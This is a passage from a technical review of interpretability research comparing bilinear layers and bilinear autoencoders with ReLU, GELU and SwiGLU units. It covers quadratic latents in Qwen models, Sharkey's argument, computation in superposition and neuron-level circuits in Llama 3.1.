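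An approximation that fits well on average can also be wrong on rare but important inputs. If the gate and linear readings in the balanced example are both 10, the unit outputs almost 100 and the quadratic predicts 52. Such readings are so rare under a normal distribution that they hardly affect the fit, but trained models produce extreme values on some tokens. Similarly, a feature like negation, which is absent from most tokens, could contribute little to the average error even if the approximation were very inaccurate when it is present. One could test this in a language model by replacing the layer with the polynomial and measuring the loss separately on the tokens where a given feature is active.

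### Quadratic features in activations

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) looks for products in a model's activation vectors instead of its layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the bilinear autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, called latents. A sparse autoencoder's latent applies a cutoff to one linear function of the activation vector, while a bilinear latent multiplies two linear functions or, in the simplest case, squares one.

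An autoencoder made of squares reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries in x. It cannot recover x itself because squares are the same for x and −x. For the earlier French legal token, x = (2, 0.5), the matrix has rows (4, 1) and (1, 0.25). The 4 and 0.25 are the squares of the two strengths, and each 1 is the product of the strengths.

Each latent has a symmetric matrix W, and its strength is xᵀWx, the same kind of expression as the output of a bilinear layer. To reconstruct xxᵀ, the autoencoder multiplies each latent's matrix by the latent's strength and adds up the results. The activations of Qwen3-0.6B, the model in this study, have 1,024 entries, so xxᵀ has more than a million. Dooms and Gauderis avoid computing it by writing the squared error as

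zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where z lists the latents' strengths and K records how much each pair of latents overlaps. If latent i multiplies the readings along lᵢ and rᵢ, its overlap with latent j is (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ). Training took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

These latents have no cutoff, so few are ever exactly zero. A training penalty instead pushes each latent to concentrate its activity on a small share of tokens. The researchers measure this by a density that is 0 if a latent responds to a single token and 1 if it responds equally to all. In layer 18, they lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening the reconstruction, although about 2 percent of latents remained dense even under a strong penalty.

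### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

In the follow-up *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) distinguish three hypotheses about how a model represents concepts. The hypotheses differ in what a single latent may compute.

| Hypothesis | Strength of a latent |
|---|---|
| Atomic | the square of one reading |
| Composite | a weighted sum of a few squared readings, taken from a pool that all latents share |
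| Quadratic | xᵀWx for any symmetric matrix W |

Composite latents are meant for concepts that occupy several dimensions. Suppose a model places the twelve months on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions. A month at angle θ with strength r has components r cos θ and r sin θ, whose squares add up to r². One composite latent can therefore detect that a month is present, with the same strength for January as for July, and the position in the plane shows which month it is. An SAE would need several latents to cover the circle. If the second square instead has a negative weight, the latent responds to the first direction in the absence of the second.

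Dooms and colleagues adopt the hypotheses as working assumptions and not as claims about what models do. The atomic one is hard to reconcile with the usual view that activations are sums of feature directions. If x = sa + tb, then

xxᵀ = s² aaᵀ + t² bbᵀ + st (abᵀ + baᵀ).

Atomic latents for a and b can supply the first two terms but not the third, which contains the product of the strengths. Every pair of active features adds another such term, so a vector that is the sum of a few directions may not have a short description unless the dictionary has latents for combinations of features as well as atomic ones.

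Like the squaring units described earlier, an atomic latent can't distinguish a positive strength from a negative one. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when both signs belong to the same concept, because an SAE needs two latents for it. But the not-good and not-bad features of the TinyStories model point in nearly opposite directions, and an atomic latent would respond to both the same way. One would need the value before squaring to tell them apart.

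They also prove that atomic latents are far more selective than linear ones, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in 1,024 dimensions when the threshold is 0.5. But this comparison applies the same threshold to a reading (the linear latent) and to its square (the atomic latent). The square exceeds 0.5 only if the reading is above 0.71 or below −0.71, so the atomic latent needs a larger reading to be active. If both latents needed a reading of the same size, the atomic latent would be active twice as often, because it responds to both signs. The theorem is therefore not a good reason to expect sparser features.

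### Results on Qwen models

Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model released in 2026. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents. The composite version had a pool of 16,384 readings but was limited to 0.1 percent of the possible weights, or about 16 readings per latent on average.

Quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error in every layer compared, followed by composite latents and then atomic latents. This order is expected because each version can express everything the stricter ones can. The improvement of composite latents over atomic ones is more useful to know, because composite latents use so few of the available weights. The remaining gap to the quadratic version suggests that composite latents still miss some structure.

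The researchers then used the eigenvalues of each latent's matrix to find how many dimensions the latent needs. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas the quadratic latents were spread over many more. Simple shapes appeared only when the autoencoder had to use few readings per latent. These shapes could still reflect the model's structure, because a restriction can help an autoencoder find structure that it would otherwise mix together. But the eigenvalues alone cannot show whether the shapes come from the model or from the restriction.

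The examples are more persuasive but also more selective. One composite latent is positive on "for" in "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" elsewhere. Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. A third responds to "drug", with the word's uses arranged between coffee, smoking and alcohol. In the earlier study, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates in Qwen3-0.6B and showed the most interesting ones, including a circle for the first digits of years. Most concepts looked like straight directions, though roughly half of the candidates had some additional curved structure.

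Because everything is a polynomial, researchers can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. Simple autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point were over 99 percent similar in their overall reconstructions. Individual latents are much less stable. In the 2026 study, when autoencoders differed only in the strength of the density penalty, agreement between individual latents was 15 to 50 percent, even though overall similarity was above 90 percent when the penalties were close. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which decomposition is most interpretable and worry less about which is true. This instability is a real difficulty for studying interactions, because an interaction between two latents means little if another training run would not have produced those latents.

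The method's formulas resemble those for bilinear layers, but they describe the autoencoder's weights rather than the model's. Analyzing a latent requires no text, although the autoencoder learned its weights from the model's activations on about 8 million tokens. If a latent multiplies two readings, the product captures a pattern in those activations, but this does not mean that any layer of Qwen multiplied them. The same autoencoder would also find quadratic latents if it were trained on the token embeddings, before any MLP layer has run.

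A bilinear layer's output along a chosen direction, xᵀQx, is a weighted sum of the entries of xxᵀ. If a few latents reconstruct xxᵀ well, the output is approximately the sum of their strengths, each multiplied by a coefficient computed from Q and the latent's matrix. In a SwiGLU model such as Qwen3, these coefficients would be only as accurate as the quadratic approximation of the layer.

Neither study tests whether Qwen uses the shapes found in its activations, and both leave interventions to future work. A researcher can remove an SAE feature by subtracting a direction from x, but removing a bilinear latent is harder. Subtracting the latent's contribution from xxᵀ usually leaves a matrix that no single vector could have produced, so the researcher must choose which activation to put back into the model. Dooms and colleagues hope that knowing a concept's exact shape will make such edits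 more reliable, for example by moving an activation along a curve rather than off it.

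## Are products easier to interpret than ReLU or GELU units?

Researchers train bilinear models, and fit polynomials to other models, because they expect products to be easier to interpret than ReLU or GELU units. "Easier to interpret" can mean four things: the layer has an exact formula, the formula is short, it predicts what happens when someone changes the input, or a person can understand it.

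A layer can meet one of these standards and fail another. The weights and activation function of any layer give an exact formula, but most readers learn nothing from it. A caption such as "responds to legal French" is easy to understand but may be wrong, and even a correct caption may describe something the network doesn't use. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey that grades claims about features, from the presence of a feature in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A claim near the top of their scale requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

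An explanation of a bilinear layer can also meet some standards of interpretability but not others. The two-eigenvector account of the not-good feature is short and makes sense to a person, but it is approximate, and Pearce and colleagues did not test it by intervention.

### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey's case for bilinear layers is mostly about the formula. He treats each hidden unit of a standard layer as a linear reading multiplied by a modifier. For a unit with reading z = g · x, the modifier is

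m(x) = φ(z) / z.

An activation function φ can be described as multiplying each linear reading in z by a modifier. With ReLU, the modifier is 1 if the reading is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the modifiers select which of a fixed set of linear readings get through. To explain why the layer produced one output feature and not another, we would have to explain the modifiers in terms of the input features. Sharkey calls this circular because, in general, the only way to find a modifier is to compute φ(z), which is the step that needed explaining.

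In a bilinear layer, the reading v · x is multiplied by g · x, which is linear in the input. A French feature at strength s adds s times a fixed number to g · x, whatever else is in the residual stream.

He then sorts layers by how their input features interact. In a linear layer, each feature contributes to the output independently of the others. Bilinear layers are what he calls additively pairwise, meaning that a feature's contribution is a sum of terms that each involve one other feature. Standard layers are fully nonlinear, so a feature's contribution depends on all the active features at once and does not split into such a sum.

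A unit that computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2) outputs 0 when only one or two of the features a, b and c are present at strength 1, but outputs 1 when all three are. The output for all three can't be predicted from tests on single features and pairs. If a bilinear layer without biases outputs 0 in all of those tests, it must also output 0 for the three together. It is predictable in this way because it can't compute a three-way AND, which takes two bilinear layers.

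Sharkey's larger hope is that people can understand a model without listing all its features, which would be impossible if it represents exponentially many. People already understand programs without listing everything they might do. He suggests that a fairly small set of output directions, and a small set of directions that modify them, could explain how the layer constructs the rest. He admits that the choice of these directions is somewhat arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether the approach works.

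The argument also assumes that researchers can understand linear maps of almost any size. If they can't, Sharkey writes, mechanistic interpretability would fail even for large linear regressions. This is a fair reply to someone who already trusts linear methods, but it doesn't show that a person can make sense of the 131,328 coefficients behind a single output feature. An archived copy of Sharkey's forum post announcing the note shows no replies, so the objections here come from other work and from the arithmetic.

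### Exact formulas for ReLU layers

Sharkey's modifiers also describe a ReLU layer exactly. For any given set of active units, every modifier is fixed and the layer is linear, so the input space divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. The description of a single unit is very simple, since ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 0 when a + b is at most 1, and a + b − 1 otherwise.

The difficulty of interpreting a layer comes from adding its units together. The sum of two quadratic formulas is another quadratic formula, so a bilinear layer on a 512-entry stream never needs more than 131,328 coefficients per output, however many units it has. Each additional ReLU unit can split existing regions of the input space in two. With 2,048 units and no biases, there can be about 10^498 regions. Text would reach only a tiny share of them, but the weights alone are not enough to identify which. GELU and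 SwiGLU layers have no such regions because their activations curve everywhere, while a ReGLU layer is quadratic within each region.

The ReLU layer, however, has the shorter formula on a single token. Suppose 30 input features are active. Within the current linear region, a bias-free ReLU layer has one coefficient per feature, or 30 for each output. A bilinear layer has one coefficient per pair of features, including each feature paired with itself, or 465 for each output. With 30 active output features, the totals are 900 and 13,950. A single input feature, such as French, contributes one term to each output of the ReLU layer, but a square and 29 products to each output of the bilinear layer.

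The bilinear formula holds at any feature strengths, but a ReLU unit's linear formula fails as soon as the unit crosses its threshold. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a + b − 1 when a = b = 1. Removing b and halving a changes the formula's value to −0.5, but the unit outputs 0.

The bilinear formula is less useful for predicting the effect of a single intervention, because one can run either kind of layer on the changed input and get the exact answer with little compute. It is more useful for questions about all possible inputs, such as how large an output could become. For inputs up to a given length, the maximum of xᵀQx is the largest eigenvalue of Q times that length squared, provided the eigenvalue is positive. The not-good feature has a largest eigenvalue of 0.62, so with 512 entries and a normalized input of length √512, its reading before any bias cannot exceed about 317. For a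 ReLU layer, one may have to search a great many regions to find the maximum. A guarantee like this could be valuable for safety, but it covers only one layer.

### What a threshold removes

Elementwise activations can remove small amounts of interference, an advantage Sharkey acknowledges. Suppose a unit should respond when features f₁ and f₂ are both present. Their directions are at right angles, and an unrelated feature c has a cosine of 0.1 with each. In the table, the product and SwiGLU units multiply the readings along f₁ and f₂, with f₁ on the SwiGLU gate. The ReLU and GELU units add the two readings and subtract 1.3 before applying the activation.

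| Features present | Product | SwiGLU | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c at 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.15 |
| f₁ at 1, c at 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.05 |
| f₁ at 0.6, f₂ at 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.05 |
| f₁ at 1, f₂ at 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The ReLU unit removes both false readings, but it also misses the two features when both are at strength 0.6. When f₁ occurs with c, the readings are 1.1 and 0.1, and when the two features are at 0.6, the readings are 0.6 and 0.6. Both pairs add up to 1.2, so a unit that receives only the sum gives the same output for both, whatever its threshold or activation function. The products are 0.11 and 0.36, a difference of about a factor of three, because a product also depends on how evenly the sum is split between the two readings.

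The product looks worse relative to the ReLU unit when many features are active. Suppose f₁ and 29 unrelated features are present at strength 1, with random directions in 512 dimensions. Each reading has a random error of about 0.24. The product should be 0 because f₂ is absent, but it is typically about 0.24 above or below 0. The ReLU unit outputs exactly 0 on 81 percent of such tokens, and its typical error over all of them is 0.10. When f₂ is also present, both units are off by about a third. The threshold thus reduces false positives but doesn't make the measured strength more accurate when both features are present. In a bilinear layer, almost no unit outputs exactly 0, so thousands of small errors reach the residual stream, although errors with random signs partly cancel.

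Thresholds also help recover features from superposition. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse features, with strengths a and b, that share a single dimension. Storing them in opposite directions gives h = a − b. If only one feature is present at a time, ReLU(h) returns a and ReLU(−h) returns b, whereas the best linear readout of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Suppose two features with strengths a and b point in opposite directions on the same line, so their combined reading is h = a − b, and only one is active at a time. A bilinear unit with a bias can compute (h² + h)/2, which recovers a if strengths are 0 or 1, since it gives 1 for h = 1 and 0 for h = −1. It fails with graded strengths, returning 3 instead of 2 when a = 2, and 1 instead of 0 when b = 2. Products preserve gradation when they combine two clean readings, but ReLU is better at separating two graded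 features on the same line.

### Computing more results than there are units

Researchers say a layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more functions than it has units. This makes interference harder to manage. Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy version in which ReLU networks compute the absolute values of many sparse inputs. They chose absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which makes the network's solution easy to study.

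In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of features when only a few features are present at once. With a separate unit ReLU(a + b − 1) for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 units. Their construction instead connects each unit to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from the sum, so a unit turns on when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the outputs of all units connected to both "French" and "legal document" then gives a readout of the AND of those two features.

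Suppose there are four such units. When only the two features are present, each unit outputs 1, so their average is 1. When the text is a French recipe, any unit that is also connected to "recipe" turns on. If one of the four has that connection, the average is 0.25 instead of 0. In the proof, the connections are chosen so that these errors shrink as the number of units grows.

Hänni and colleagues show that the number of units only has to grow roughly like m^(2/3), even if the features arrive in superposition. This rate leaves out powers of log m, which are large for realistic sizes. In the simplest version, where each feature has its own input, the proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² units for an error of ε. If the unstated constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, this is more than one unit per pair of features until m reaches about 400,000. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are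 asymptotic and cover only features that are on or off.

The construction would fail if features varied in strength. If French alone is active at strength 2, every unit connected to it outputs 1, so every pair that includes French appears to be present. If two features are each active at strength 0.5, no unit turns on.

These units would also mislead someone trying to interpret them, because each one responds to many unrelated pairs and the evidence for any one pair is an average over several units. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover every AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Recovering an AND from a trained layer is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it, and even weaker evidence that later layers use it.

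The corresponding construction with products is simple. A bilinear layer has one unit for each distinct product of two stream entries, counting squares, so a stream with r entries needs r(r + 1)/2 units. A linear readout can then recover (f₁ · x)(f₂ · x) for any two feature directions. This works for graded strengths, and there can be many more features than entries as long as their directions overlap little. However, a 512-entry stream would need 131,328 units, and 2,048 units are enough for only 63 entries. Random directions in 63 dimensions typically have cosines of magnitude about 0.13, so the interference would be slightly worse than in the example with c.

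A more basic limit applies to both kinds of unit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives it by counting the functions that one architecture must be able to compute with different weights. For example, if the architecture must be able to compute any list of 10,000 pairs chosen from 499,500, its weights must distinguish almost 499,500^10,000 lists, which takes about 189,000 bits. The argument does not depend on how the network computes, so it holds for every activation function. It implies that n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many.

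Adler and Shavit point out that an earlier construction for ANDs beats this limit by keeping inputs and outputs out of superposition. Their counting argument also applies to explanations. A complete explanation of a layer that computes 10,000 arbitrary pairs has to specify which pairs they are, which takes about 189,000 bits whether the layer multiplies or uses thresholds. Changing the activation function can remove needless complexity from the explanation, but it can't reduce the information needed to specify the function itself.

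It is unclear how much of this happens in trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the AND problem in a toy ReLU model and describes the resulting circuits as dense. In a different toy model, 50 ReLU units appeared to compute 100 functions, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the effect disappears without it. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. All of these results come from ReLU networks far smaller than a language model.

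### Circuits of individual SwiGLU units

The best evidence that interpretability does not require an exact formula comes from a SwiGLU model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the hidden units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parent is" and "The parents are." For each of four sentence types, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences. They then tested the top-ranked units on 40 other pairs by fixing all the remaining units at their average outputs and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

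About 200 units preserved nearly all of it, and averaging out only those units removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about as large to do as well. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector. Each entry mixes many hidden units, and circuits of such entries were about 100 times larger.

The ranking method treats each SwiGLU unit much like a bilinear one. For a given input, it holds the sigmoid at its current value, so the unit's output is a fixed number times (g · x)(v · x). It then gives each of the two readings, g · x and v · x, half of the credit. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6 and each gets 3. Multiplying each reading by its ordinary gradient would give each 6, so the total credit would be twice the product. Halving corrects the total, but it doesn't show that neither reading would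 have produced anything without the other.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important units and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling the activity of any group changed the model's top answer, except for the group for the general concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single unit in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

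These circuits predict the effects of interventions, and a person can partly understand them. But they are too long. Preserving over 80 percent of the verb preference took about 100,000 connections between units, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The Dallas example also looks simpler than the full circuit because the researchers selected its 23 units by their descriptions.

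The results undermine the claim that elementwise activations make units impossible to interpret. They are weaker evidence against the claim that products are easier to interpret, because SwiGLU units are themselves products with an extra sigmoid factor. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may have made units easier to interpret by letting models represent more features without losing sparsity. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on models with other types of MLP layer. In a bilinear language model, individual units might be as good a starting point for interpretation as eigenvectors.

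### A fair comparison

A literature search found no study that trains matched bilinear, SwiGLU, ReLU and GELU language models and compares how interpretable they are. Existing comparisons, such as those by Shazeer and by Pearce and colleagues, mostly concern performance. For example, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reported average benchmark scores of 42.79 for GELU and 42.95 for SwiGLU after training on 112 billion tokens. Nema and colleagues came closest to comparing interpretability, but they used tasks whose answers are products, which favors bilinear layers.

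A fair test would use four language models with the same number of parameters, trained on the same text with several random seeds. Researchers should compare them at equal loss, since a worse model might be easier to explain only because it has learned less.

Interaction matrices are exact only for the bilinear model, so using them on all four models would decide the result in advance. Researchers should interpret each model with the method that suits it best, such as Belrose and Rigg's polynomial approximations for the GELU model. Circuits of individual units could serve as a common baseline, since Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary method with them. The researchers would pick output features at random and measure how accurately each explanation predicts the features' strengths on new text as the number of coefficients grows.

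To test predictions about interactions, they could change two features separately and together. If y(a, b) is the output at strengths a and b, the quantity

y(a, b) − y(a, 0) − y(0, b) + y(0, 0)

measures what the two features do jointly beyond their separate effects. For a product it rises from 1 to 4 when both strengths go from 1 to 2. For ReLU(a + b − 1) it is 1 in both cases, and for SiLU(a) × b it rises from 0.73 to 3.52. One can measure it in any layer without having a formula, and then check whether the explanation predicted it. Repeating the measurement on next-word probabilities would show whether the rest of the model uses the interaction.

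To test whether people can understand the explanations, researchers could ask readers to use them to estimate how strongly an output feature responds to new passages, without telling the readers which model each explanation came from. Some explanations should come from SAEs with nearly random directions, as a control. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which such SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so an explanation can look convincing even when its features have little to do with what the model learned.
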